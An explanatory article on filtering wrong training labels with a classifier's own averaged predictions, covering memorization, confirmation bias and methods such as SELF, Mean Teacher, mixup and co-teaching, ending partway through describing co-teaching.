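# Filtering wrong labels with a model's own averaged predictions, and the risk of confirming its mistakes

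## Wrong labels, memorization and learning from a model's own predictions

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, for example photographs into "cat" and "dog". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples. Each training picture comes with a label naming its category, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until the network's predictions match the labels. Almost every large training set contains some wrong labels, which researchers call label noise. The noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong.

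A network that trains for long enough on data with some wrong labels reproduces them along with the right ones, and often does worse on new pictures as a result. One remedy is to treat a label as doubtful when the network's own predictions contradict it. This requires few extra resources, but the network learned from the same labels it is supposed to check. The method works only because networks tend to learn the correct labels before they memorize the wrong ones.

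### Where wrong labels come from

Expert labeling is slow and expensive, so people who build large datasets look for substitutes. In *SELF*, a paper on a method for filtering labels, Nguyen, Mummadi and colleagues (2019) name two cheap ones, crowds of non-experts and tags or search terms from the web.

The error rate of crowd workers is known fairly exactly for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had each of its 50,000 training pictures relabeled by three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A single worker was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of the three was wrong 9% of the time. At least one worker erred on 40.2% of the pictures, and all three agreed on 60.3%. These figures imply that all three workers chose the same wrong class on roughly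 240 pictures, where a majority vote cannot correct the label.

Labels collected from the web go wrong in a different way. A crawler typically labels an image with a class name from the surrounding text or with the search term that found it. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, collected 212,588 images, mostly through Google's image search, and had three to five people check each one. They found that nearly a third of the labels were wrong.

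Labels can also come from another model, often a weaker one, whose mistakes then become training data for its successor.

### Three kinds of noise

Symmetric noise changes a label to each of the other classes with equal probability. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, a picture of a cat keeps its label with probability 0.6 and gets each of the nine wrong labels, such as "truck" or "frog", with probability 0.4/9, or about 0.044. Real annotators rarely make mistakes this evenly, but researchers can easily add such noise to a well-labeled dataset, and they then know which labels are wrong.

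Asymmetric noise flips each class's labels mostly to particular other classes, such as cat to dog or truck to automobile. Every picture within a class is equally likely to be mislabeled.

With instance-dependent noise, that last assumption no longer holds, and the chance of an error depends on the picture itself. A sharp photograph of a cat nearly always gets the right label, but a dark, blurred one is often labeled "dog".

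Human errors are of this last kind. Wei and colleagues sorted the pictures of each class into five groups by visual similarity and compared the mistakes across groups. The mistakes clearly differed between groups, which would not be expected if they depended only on the class. The human labels also contain strongly asymmetric errors. In CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with a hundred classes, workers confused snakes and worms with each other in about 20% of cases. A few of the "errors" are arguable. For example, workers tended to write "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, when the official label is "flatfish".

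### Memorization, and what networks learn first

The modern discussion starts with *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks on the result without changing any settings. The networks still reached zero training error, but they were right on only about 10% of new pictures, which is chance for ten classes. Fitting labels without learning a rule that carries over to other examples is called memorization. The experiment showed that networks have ample capacity for it, and that training on random labels takes only modestly longer than on true ones.

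It left open what happens when most labels are right. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels and tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and then memorize. They also found that some forms of regularization (techniques that limit how closely a network fits its training data) slow memorization while barely affecting what the network learns from real data. The most effective was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

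More recently, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured both phases in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with 40% symmetric noise. After five epochs (passes through the training set), the network predicted the true digit rather than the wrong label for 95.7% of the mislabeled images. Memorization began around epoch 12. By epoch 200, the network reproduced 98% of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new images had dropped from a peak of 96.5% to 65.9%.

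*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) explains why networks learn the right labels before they memorize the wrong ones in terms of the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the weights. Each example pushes the network toward its label with a strength that depends on how far the predicted probability of that label falls short of 1. At the start, a network with ten classes gives every label a probability of about 0.1, so every example pushes with a strength of about 0.9. The right labels are in the majority and their pushes add up. The wrong ones, if they are random, largely cancel one another, as the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) also notes.

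Later in training, the wrong labels dominate the updates. Once the network gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.95 on a correctly labeled picture, that picture pushes with a strength of only 0.05. If a cat is labeled "truck" and the network gives that label a probability of 0.02, the picture pushes with a strength of 0.98, about twenty times as hard. The network then fits the wrong labels one by one. Liu and colleagues proved that both phases occur even in a linear classifier that separates two clouds of points, so the pattern is not specific to deep networks.

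The argument depends on wrong labels being inconsistent with each other. Baygorrea and Gomes also ran an asymmetric version that changed every altered label to the next digit, so that a 3 became a 4. At a noise rate of 40%, the network gave the wrong label for 21% of the mislabeled images after one epoch, compared with 0.8% under symmetric noise. It had hardly memorized anything by then. It predicted the next digit almost as often for correctly labeled images, so it had learned the error as a pattern.

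Studies of natural label noise support this. Jiang and colleagues used the gap between a network's peak and final accuracy to estimate how much it had learned before memorizing. The gap was large with symmetric noise but much smaller with web labels, where it approached zero on a dataset of car models, so they suggested that networks may not learn patterns first on such data. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorize human errors more readily than artificial errors at the same noise rate, which they attributed to people mislabeling ambiguous pictures.

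The order in which a network fits right and wrong labels can also depend on how it is trained. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) with some wrong answers mixed in. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones, and a similar order appeared on MNIST. In both cases, every update used the whole training set. Networks usually train on small batches, as in Baygorrea and Gomes's experiment, so these results limit the early-learning rule more than they overturn it.

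Memorization does not always hurt accuracy. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes networks trained on pictures of cats and dogs with a fifth of the labels randomized. The larger and deeper networks made their fewest errors on new pictures only after they had fitted all the randomized labels. Language models can also memorize wrong labels and still generalize. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models trained on sums that included false ones, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143, first learned to generalize and then memorized the false sums. They ended up nearly perfect on both the false sums and new, correct ones. But however well a network does on new examples, once it reproduces a wrong label on a training example, its prediction there no longer contradicts the label and so can't help find the error.

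### Pseudo-labels and moving averages

A pseudo-label is a label produced by a model and then used as a training target. Training a model on its own pseudo-labels is called self-training. This is appealing when labeled examples are scarce and unlabeled ones are plentiful, and it also makes pictures whose original labels look wrong usable for training.

A single prediction is unreliable, both as a pseudo-label and as a check on an existing label. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a cat picture labeled "tiger". Other cat pictures push the network toward "cat", while the wrong label pushes it back toward "tiger", so its prediction swings from one epoch to the next. The standard remedy is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models so that their individual errors partly cancel. Training many networks takes a lot of computation, but a self-ensemble gets a similar effect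 from one network by averaging its predictions, or its weights, over different moments of training. The version that averages weights is known as Mean Teacher.

The usual average is a moving average, which gives recent values more weight:

new average = α × old average + (1 − α) × new prediction

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average forgets. Suppose that α is 0.5, that "cat" and "tiger" are the only classes, and that the average starts at the first prediction. For the mislabeled cat, four epochs might go like this:

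| Epoch | Predicted probability of "cat" | Moving average for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.6625 |

In epoch 3 the network gives "tiger" a probability of 0.60, so that epoch's prediction matches the wrong label. The average probability of "cat" still stays above one half, so the average contradicts the label in every epoch. Averaging cannot help when the predictions favor the same wrong class every time. If the network had given "cat" probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, the average would have favored "tiger" throughout.

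### Purity and recall

Label filtering removes the labels judged wrong from the supervised loss, the measure of mismatch between predictions and labels that training tries to reduce. Training may still use the pictures without their labels. A filter's performance is described by its purity, the share of kept labels that are right, and its recall, the share of all right labels that it keeps. Keeping only the few labels rated most likely to be right can raise purity, but it lowers recall.

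The MNIST figures show that the filter's performance depends heavily on timing. If 400 of 1,000 images are mislabeled, a rule that keeps every label matching the network's current prediction would keep 591 labels at epoch 5, at most 12 of them wrong. Its purity would be at least 98% and its recall at least 96%. At epoch 200, it would keep 987 labels, 392 of them wrong. Recall would be 99%, but purity would fall to 60%, the same as with no filter. Calculating these values requires knowing the true labels, which is why so many experiments use artificial noise.

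### Confirmation bias

Suppose a badly lit photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", and several other dark cats in the training set carry the same wrong label. The network has learned from them and gives this picture a probability of 0.55 for "dog". Because the prediction matches the label, the filter keeps the label. Training on it raises the predicted probability to 0.70, then to 0.90. The moving average also favors "dog", because every value that enters it is above one half. The label now appears to have strong support, although the network has received no new information about the picture.

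The error can also spread, because what the network learns from one picture affects its predictions for similar ones. It may start to predict "dog" for a dark cat correctly labeled "cat". The filter would then remove the correct label, and the next round would have one fewer example that could correct the mistake.

In machine learning, this loop is called confirmation bias. The model grows more confident in its own errors because it trains on them. The loop is shorter with pseudo-labels, since the network supplies the label "dog" itself. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) showed that naive pseudo-labeling overfits to incorrect pseudo-labels. *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) credits the term to that paper and to Antti Tarvainen and Harri Valpola's 2017 paper on Mean Teacher.

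The English psychologist Peter Wason coined the term "confirmation bias" for people's tendency to seek out and favor information that supports what they already believe. A network's error grows without any such tendency, because training raises the probability of whatever target the network receives, and the network's own earlier prediction either supplied that target or was used to approve it.

A network's agreement with a label is informative only if the network would probably have disagreed had the label been wrong. This was true of the MNIST network at epoch 5 but not at epoch 200, and it was never true for the dark cat. Researchers disagree about when such agreement is evidence that the label is right. Some think it is enough to drop the labels that a model's averaged predictions contradict. Others want a second network and stronger regularization as a check, others would correct doubtful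 labels instead of discarding them, and still others want evidence from outside the model.

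## The case for filtering labels by the model's own averaged predictions

The first of the four views is that one network can clean its own training labels if its predictions are averaged over time. The main example is SELF (self-ensemble label filtering), which Nguyen and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020. SELF drops every label that the network's averaged prediction contradicts. It doesn't need a second, independently trained network, an estimate of the noise rate, or a set of examples known to be labeled correctly.

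The argument relies on the early-learning pattern. Until the network memorizes a wrong label, an average over many epochs should identify it as wrong more reliably than any single prediction. SELF averages both predictions and weights, and takes both methods from earlier work on learning from very few labels.

### Averaging predictions: temporal ensembling

Semi-supervised learning trains a network on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Unlabeled pictures are useful because the network's prediction for a picture should stay the same if the picture is shifted slightly or flipped, and checking this requires no label. Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, turned this requirement into a training signal in two ways.

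In the simpler one, the Π-model, the network processes each picture twice. Dropout and the random shifts and flips differ between the two passes, so the predictions differ too, and training penalizes the squared difference between them. Later papers call this penalty the consistency loss. It applies to every picture, while the supervised loss applies only to those with labels. The weight of the consistency loss has to start at zero and rise slowly, over the first 80 epochs in these experiments. Otherwise the network easily gets stuck without learning to classify meaningfully, since giving the same answer for every picture brings the consistency loss to zero.

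Temporal ensembling replaces one of the two passes with an average of predictions from earlier epochs. After each epoch, the new prediction for a picture updates a stored moving average Z, for which Laine and Aila set α to 0.6. The latest epoch then has a weight of 0.4, the one before it 0.24, and the last five together account for 92% of the total. Because Z starts at zero, its early values are too small, so they divide it by 1 − αᵗ, where t is the number of epochs so far. If the first prediction for "cat" is 0.70, Z is 0.28, and dividing by 0.4 restores 0.70. The network then trains toward this corrected average. Training runs about twice as fast with one pass per picture instead of two, and the targets are less noisy because they combine several epochs, but the method has to store one number for every picture and class. With 4,000 labeled pictures from CIFAR-10, the error rate fell from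 34.85% to 12.16%.

Laine and Aila also tested temporal ensembling on noisy labels. They gave random labels to part of SVHN, a set of 73,257 photographs of house-number digits, and trained on the whole set. Ordinary training lost accuracy even when the random part was small. With temporal ensembling, accuracy hardly dropped when half the labels were random, and it stayed above 90% when 80% were. For the heavier noise, they raised the weight of the consistency loss to a hundred times its usual value.

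Their explanation is that the consistency loss smooths the network's predictions, so similar pictures form clusters that share a prediction. The labels are then needed only to determine each cluster's class, which works as long as right labels outnumber those of any one wrong class. With ten digits and 80% random labels, a tenth of the random labels are right by chance, so about 28% of the labels in a cluster of 3s are "3", while each other digit accounts for only 8%. If all the wrong labels had been "8" instead, they would have made up 72% of the cluster, and smoothing would have moved the predictions for the remaining pictures toward "8".

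### Averaging weights: Mean Teacher

Temporal ensembling refreshes each picture's target only once per epoch, so on a large dataset new learning reaches the targets slowly. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, averaged the network's weights instead, which allows an update after every training step:

θ′ₜ = αθ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θₜ

Here θ denotes the weights of the "student", the network that learns by gradient descent, and θ′ the weights of the "teacher", a copy that changes only through this formula. At each step both networks classify the same pictures. Gradient descent adjusts the student to fit the labels and move closer to the teacher's predictions, and the formula then averages the student's new weights into the teacher's. On SVHN, Tarvainen and Valpola set α to 0.99 early in training, when the student improves quickly and its old weights should soon lose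 influence, and to 0.999 afterward, so the average covers roughly the last thousand steps.

The teacher's targets made up for a severe shortage of labels. With 250 labeled digits from SVHN, the error rate was 27.77% for training on the labels alone, 9.69% for the Π-model and 4.35% for Mean Teacher. With 500 labels, Mean Teacher had an error rate of 4.18%, compared with 5.12% for temporal ensembling. When every image was labeled, Mean Teacher and the Π-model performed almost identically.

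Tarvainen and Valpola knew that a network could get stuck on its own mistakes, a problem they called confirmation bias. Some of the targets it generates are wrong, and if the consistency loss outweighs the supervised loss, the network stops learning anything new. Their remedy was to improve the targets, and they found signs of a virtuous cycle in which the teacher and student improve each other. When they cut the link from teacher to student, learning slowed and overfitting began earlier.

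In those experiments the labels were few but reliable, so the supervised loss could correct the teacher when it was wrong. When labels are noisy, some of that correction is wrong too. Nguyen and colleagues made a related criticism of earlier semi-supervised methods for noisy data, including temporal ensembling. They argued that these methods keep every wrong label in the supervised loss, and the network ends up fitting them. They concluded that averaging has to be combined with a way to remove labels.

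### How SELF works

SELF alternates between training and filtering:

1. Train a student and a Mean Teacher on the whole training set, with all the labels in the supervised loss. Stop once accuracy on a validation set (pictures held back from training) has not improved for 50 epochs, and keep the best model.
2. Run this model on every training picture and add the new prediction to the picture's moving average.
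3. Compare each original label with the class that has the highest average probability. Drop the label if the two differ and keep it if they match.
4. Train again, starting from the best model so far. The supervised loss now covers only the kept labels, while the consistency loss still covers every picture.
5. Return to step 2 if the new model is at least as accurate on the validation set. Otherwise stop and use the best model.

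The pseudocode updates the average once per round, as above, although the text also describes collecting predictions over training epochs. The average starts at zero, as in temporal ensembling, but needs no correction here because scaling all the probabilities by the same factor does not change which class has the highest probability.

Each round applies the filter to all the original labels, not just those that survived the previous round, so SELF can recover a label it dropped earlier. This matters most for unusual pictures. Suppose a kitten photographed from behind has the correct label "cat", but the first round's model gives "dog" a probability of 0.55 and "cat" only 0.40. SELF drops the label. The network still learns from easier cats, and in the next round it gives this picture 0.65 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog". If α is 0.5 and the average started at the first prediction, the averages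 are now 0.525 for "cat" and 0.425 for "dog", so SELF restores the label. Nguyen and colleagues expect this to happen often, because learning from easy examples improves predictions for similar but harder ones, so the network gets better at telling a hard picture from a mislabeled one.

A filter that removes only labels can also be strict without shrinking the set of images, because the error lies in the label and not in the image. Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues (2019), some of whom also worked on SELF, made this argument in *Robust Learning under Label Noise with Iterative Noise-Filtering*, which described a forerunner of SELF a few months before the SELF paper. They also objected to the common practice of giving doubtful labels a small weight, since even a weight of 0.01 can leave a strong learning signal. In SELF, a label counts either fully or not at all.

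SELF drops suspect labels without replacing them, while later methods such as SELC estimate what the correct label should have been. Nguyen and colleagues argued that finding the true class can be very hard when there are many classes, even when it is easy to see that the label is wrong. If the noise is sufficiently random, the remaining labels will represent the data well enough.

The validation set is noisy too, but it is often still useful for selecting a network. In the CIFAR experiments, SELF trained on 45,000 pictures and validated on 5,000 with the same noise rate. The individual errors in the two sets were unrelated, so memorizing the training errors did not help the network match the validation labels. Memorizing them does help if annotators make the same kind of mistake in both sets. For example, if most dark cats are labeled "dog" in both, a network that learns this mistake will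 score higher on validation, and SELF will select it.

### Why agreement says something about a label

The filter's purity depends on three numbers: the noise rate η, the chance a that the model's prediction matches a right label, and the chance b that it repeats a wrong one. Of all the labels, a share (1 − η)a is right and kept, and a share ηb is wrong and kept, so

purity = (1 − η)a / ((1 − η)a + ηb)

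Recall is simply a.

If 1,000 pictures have a noise rate of 40% and the model's predictions match 85% of the right labels, the filter keeps 510 of the 600 right labels. If the model also predicts the true class for 85% of the mislabeled pictures, and its errors are unrelated to the wrong labels, the other 15% of its predictions spread over nine wrong classes. The chance that it matches a picture's wrong label is then 0.15/9, or 1/60, so the filter keeps about 7 of the 400 wrong labels and its purity is 98.7%. If the model instead repeats half of the wrong labels, the filter keeps 200 of them and purity falls to 71.8%. Recall is 85% in both cases, so counting only the right labels that survive would not reveal the difference.

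We can also write the same formula in terms of odds. Before filtering, the odds that a label is right are (1 − η)/η, and the filter multiplies them by a/b. In the example, the starting odds are 1.5 to 1. The filter multiplies them by 51 if the errors are independent, but by only 1.7 if the model repeats half the wrong labels.

Wen, Kalander and colleagues (2021), in *An Ensemble Noise-Robust K-fold Cross-Validation Selection Method for Noisy Labels*, derived this formula for symmetric noise and measured purity and recall for a related filter. They split CIFAR-10 into ten parts, trained a network on nine, predicted the labels of the tenth, and rotated until every picture had a prediction from a network that had not trained on it. They did this five times and kept a label if at least two of the five predictions matched it. At 40% noise the filter kept 27,505 labels, of which 27,130 were right,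 a purity of 98.6%. At 80% noise it kept 9,070, of which 6,602 (72.8%) were right. The filter still kept only about 6% of the wrong labels at 80% noise, but purity was low because wrong labels outnumbered right ones four to one and the filter now kept only 66% of the right ones.

A network trained for too long can reproduce label noise even on pictures it has not seen. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, trained a large network on one half of CIFAR-10 until it converged, then applied it to the other half. It could not have memorized the labels there, but it made errors at the same rate as the training labels. If 40% of cats in the training half were labeled "dog", it predicted "dog" for about 40% of new cats. This makes *a* equal to 1 − η. For ten classes at 40% noise, their formulas give a purity of 95.3% with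 symmetric noise and 69.2% with asymmetric noise. Purity is lower with asymmetric noise because a wrong prediction for a mislabeled picture always matches the wrong label, which rarely happens with symmetric noise. The measured values followed the formulas closely. A smaller network trained for only 50 epochs did better than the formulas predict, which fits the early-learning pattern.

Chen and colleagues concluded that a network should not be used to filter labels it was trained on. SELF does not follow this rule in its first round, when it trains the network on every label. It relies on early stopping, the averaged teacher and the averaged predictions to keep b low until the first filtering.

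Once the first filter drops a label, that label no longer affects the supervised loss. The network's later predictions for the picture then come mainly from other pictures, so they provide a nearly independent test of the label. The test is not fully independent because each round continues from the previous best model, which may retain traces of the label. A wrong label that passes the first filter stays in the supervised loss, and training on it can lead to confirmation bias. SELF is therefore well equipped to restore a label it removed by mistake but poorly equipped to remove a wrong label it kept, even though it applies the same rule to both.

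### Results on artificial noise

Nguyen and colleagues compared SELF with ten earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with symmetric noise in the training and validation sets and correct labels in the test set. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | 60% | 80% | CIFAR-100, 40% noise | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 89.00 | 82.70 | 67.92 | 68.00 | 54.04 | 35.00 |
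| SELF | 93.70 | 93.15 | 69.91 | 71.98 | 66.21 | 42.09 |
| SELF with 1,000 clean validation images | 95.10 | 93.77 | 79.93 | 74.76 | 68.35 | 46.43 |

On CIFAR-10, SELF lost only about half a point of accuracy when label noise rose from 40% to 60%, while the best earlier method lost more than six. At 80% noise, SELF lost another 23 points. These results are now outdated. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) lists scores of up to 95.9% on CIFAR-10 and 74.2% on CIFAR-100 at 80% symmetric noise.

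Some of SELF's lead came from the choice of network. The compared methods used different architectures, so Nguyen and colleagues also ran SELF on several of their networks. It stayed ahead everywhere except on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise. In that case, SELF reached 63.59% accuracy using the standard ResNet34 network, while a method that only changes the loss function reached 67.92%.

The bottom row of the table concerns deciding when to stop. SELF uses the 1,000 clean images only to choose among models, not for training, but they still add ten points at 80% noise on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues attributed most of the drop without them to the filter's reliance on an extremely noisy validation set.

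Noisy validation labels are a poor measure of a model's true accuracy when the noise is high. With ten classes and a noise rate of η, a model that predicts the true class with probability q matches the noisy labels at a rate of (1 − η)q + η(1 − q)/9. One more point of true accuracy raises this rate by 0.56 points at 40% noise, but by only 0.11 points at 80% noise. With 5,000 noisy validation labels, the sampling error at 80% noise is therefore equivalent to nearly five points of true accuracy, compared with little more than one point for 1,000 clean images. Some of this error cancels when SELF compares similar models on the same images, but a filtering run could still easily stop too early or accept a worse model.

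Asymmetric noise was harder. The fairest comparison uses ResNet34 for both kinds of noise:

| ResNet34 at 40% noise | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.13 | 89.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.71 | 53.83 |

Nguyen and colleagues described the drop in accuracy under asymmetric noise as small. On CIFAR-10 it is only two points, but that comparison makes the method look better than it should. The asymmetric version changed labels in only five of the ten classes (truck, bird, deer, cat and dog), so a flipping probability of 40% made just 20% of all labels wrong. SELF scored lower even though half as many labels were wrong. On CIFAR-100, the asymmetric version affected every class, changing each wrong label to the next class in the list. The noise rates were therefore equal, and accuracy fell by 13 points. SELF still did better than the alternatives tested on the same data, where ordinary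 training reached 42.74% and the best of the other methods 47.66%.

The largest experiment used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with 40% of the labels wrong. A ResNeXt50 network classified 56.25% of new pictures correctly after ordinary training, 62.96% with Mean Teacher and 71.31% with SELF. The best earlier result was 65.10%, from a more powerful network. For ImageNet, the filter used a looser rule that kept any label among the five most probable classes.

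### Which part does the work

SELF combines several techniques, and the view that a model can filter its own labels depends on how much the filter contributes. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by switching components on and off. The accuracies, again in percent and for symmetric noise, were as follows:

| | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 40% noise | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
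| Ordinary training | 83.20 | 41.37 | 53.18 | 19.92 |
| Filtering alone | 87.35 | 49.58 | 61.40 | 23.42 |
| Mean Teacher alone | 93.70 | 52.50 | 65.85 | 26.31 |
| Both, without averaged predictions | 93.77 | 57.40 | 71.69 | 38.61 |
| Full SELF | 93.70 | 69.91 | 71.98 | 42.09 |

Filtering by the network's current predictions alone gave a modest gain, but Mean Teacher, which removes no labels, gave a larger one in every column. Averaging the predictions made a big difference only under the heaviest noise, where it added 12.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on CIFAR-100. At 40% noise its effect was a few tenths of a point at most. Differences that small mean little because the paper reports no spread across runs.

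It is also unclear whether filtering helped on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, because the paper reports two scores for Mean Teacher alone. One is the 93.70% given above, which matches full SELF and would mean that the filter added nothing to weight averaging. The other is 90.4%, from another comparison, which would mean that the filter and the averaged predictions together added 3.3 points. The paper does not explain the difference. At 80% noise, both comparisons give Mean Teacher 52.5%, so the evidence for filtering is much stronger there, as it is on CIFAR-100.

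Keeping the pictures whose labels had been dropped also clearly improved accuracy. When the filter deleted these examples instead, accuracy at 80% noise fell from 69.91% to 59.98% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.09% to 35.53% on CIFAR-100. At that noise rate, only about 9,000 of the 45,000 training labels are right, so even a perfect filter that deleted examples would discard four fifths of the pictures. At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, deletion lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

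Nguyen and colleagues also tried two more aggressive ways of using the dropped pictures. One trained the network away from each dropped label by raising the probability of every other class. The other rewarded confident predictions, whether or not they were correct. Combined with filtering, neither exceeded 53.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, far behind the full method. Rewarding confidence amplifies whatever the network currently predicts, including its errors. The consistency loss is more conservative because it only pulls the student toward an average of its own past.

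These experiments measure the filter only indirectly, because they report accuracy on new pictures and not the share of kept labels that are correct. Training accuracy on CIFAR-100 approached 100% as filtering went on, and the paper takes this as a sign that SELF had removed the inconsistencies from the labels. But SELF keeps only labels that match the network's averaged prediction, so high accuracy on the kept labels is expected whether they are right or wrong. The test accuracies are better evidence, and they show that SELF worked on randomly scattered errors.

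### Averaging losses over saved networks

A later method, self-ensemble-based robust training (SRT), is meant to keep the network's current state out of the decision. *Learning from Data with Noisy Labels Using Temporal Self-Ensemble* (Lee, Baik and colleagues, 2022) describes it. SRT varies the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, in cycles of typically 20 epochs. The rate jumps up at the start of each cycle and gradually declines to zero by the end, when SRT saves a copy of the network's weights.

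To judge a label, SRT adds the scores from the two latest saved copies of the network. Each score combines the copy's loss on the given label with the disagreement between its predictions for two altered versions of the picture. Within each training batch, SRT keeps the labels with the lowest totals. After an initial phase, the share it keeps is 1 − η, where η is the noise rate, so unlike SELF, it requires a known or estimated noise rate. SRT leaves out the current network's score because once that network has memorized a wrong label, its loss on the label is low and the label would be kept. Lee and colleagues call this problem self-bias.

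Their experiments used a small seven-layer network, so the scores are not comparable with SELF's. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, filtering by the current network's loss gave 67.10% accuracy. Using the saved copies raised it to 83.64%, comparing two versions of each picture instead raised it to 83.72%, and combining the two techniques raised it to 85.66%. Either technique alone produced most of the gain, much as Mean Teacher alone did in SELF at moderate noise.

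Lee and colleagues separately tested leaving out the current network, at 80% noise and with everything else equal. Accuracy was 36.28% with the current network alone, 38.72% with the two saved copies and 37.45% with all three. They expected this order, but the standard deviations over five runs were between 3.0 and 5.2 points, so the experiment cannot show that leaving out the current network helps. There is also reason to expect little benefit, because the saved copies come from the same training run. If the network fitted a wrong label two cycles ago, that label has a low loss in both copies.

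## The case for a second network and stronger regularization

SRT's saved copies and SELF's averages both come from the network they are supposed to check. A second group of researchers thinks this lets errors accumulate, and that changes to training can prevent it. One change is stronger regularization, which keeps a network from growing confident in targets it supplied itself. The other is a second network with different starting weights, so each network can choose examples for the other.

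### Regularizing a network against its own pseudo-labels

Arazo and colleagues studied pseudo-labels in semi-supervised learning, where the few given labels are correct. They used soft pseudo-labels, which means the target for an unlabeled picture is the full set of probabilities the network gave it, such as 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat", instead of just "dog". The network first trains for ten epochs on only the labeled pictures. It then trains on all the pictures, and its latest predictions become the new pseudo-labels at the end of each epoch.

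A prediction of 0.55 already matches a soft target of 0.55, so the target alone does not make the network more confident. Because the network can get stuck with vague predictions, the loss includes a term that rewards concentrating the probability on one class. That term pushes wrong predictions toward certainty as well as right ones. Arazo and colleagues found that the network's certainty in its wrong predictions rose dramatically during naive training.

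Their main remedy is mixup, which Hongyi Zhang and three co-authors introduced in 2018. The network trains on blends of two pictures, x_p and x_q, whose labels are blended in the same proportion:

x = δx_p + (1 − δ)x_q

y = δy_p + (1 − δ)y_q

Here δ is a random number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.7, blending a cat image with a truck image produces an image in which each pixel is 70% cat and 30% truck, with a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "truck". Such targets discourage extreme confidence, and blending dilutes any wrong pseudo-label before it reaches the network. The pseudo-labels still come from unblended images, so each image needs a second pass through the network.

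The table gives the error rates on held-out pictures, in percent.

| | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labels | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| With at least 16 labeled pictures per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| With mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| With both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

With 4,000 labels, most of the improvement came from mixup. With 500, mixup was not enough, because only about one picture in each batch of 100 then had a real label, and the pseudo-labels outweighed it. Requiring at least 16 labeled pictures per batch, which meant repeating them often, cut the error from 32.10% to 13.68%. Requiring 64 raised the error to 19.40%, perhaps because the network then saw too few unlabeled pictures.

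How well these remedies worked depended on the network and the training settings. With 500 labels and both remedies, a different architecture, Wide ResNet-28-2, still had an error rate of 29.50%. It fitted incorrect pseudo-labels and failed to learn the labeled pictures properly. A little dropout lowered the error to 14.14%, but more dropout raised it to 30.56%. On the original network, increasing the weight of the reward for confidence from 0.4 to 2 raised the error from 13.68% to 25.92%.

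The final version added dropout and random color changes. With 500 labels, it had a test error of 8.80%, compared with 27.45% for Mean Teacher on the same architecture. A self-trained network with enough regularization can therefore do much better than Mean Teacher, the self-ensemble that SELF builds on, at least when the given labels are correct.

Regularization also has to work early. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) trained a small network on toy data shaped like two crescents. The pseudo-labels ended up about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. Training corrected few wrong pseudo-labels after the first 25 iterations. Adding better pseudo-labels for five epochs helped most at the start of training.

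The batch minimum works because the repeated labels are right. On noisy data, it would also repeat wrong labels unless someone had checked them. Mixup doesn't need checked labels. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) tested it in *DivideMix* on CIFAR-10 with half the labels randomized. Ordinary training peaked at 79.4% accuracy and ended at 57.9%. Mixup peaked at 87.1% and ended at 77.6%, so it slowed memorization but didn't stop it.

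### Two networks that choose examples for each other

Co-teaching leaves the targets alone and changes who selects the training examples. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, started from a simpler method, the self-paced version of MentorNet, in which one network trains on the examples where its own loss is lowest. They argued that this is close to self-training and accumulates errors in the same way. Co-teaching trains two networks, A and B, on the same batches:

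1. Both networks compute their loss on every example in the batch.
2. Each selects the examples with the lowest loss. The share it keeps starts at 100% and falls as training goes on.
3. A updates its weights on B's selection, and B on A's.

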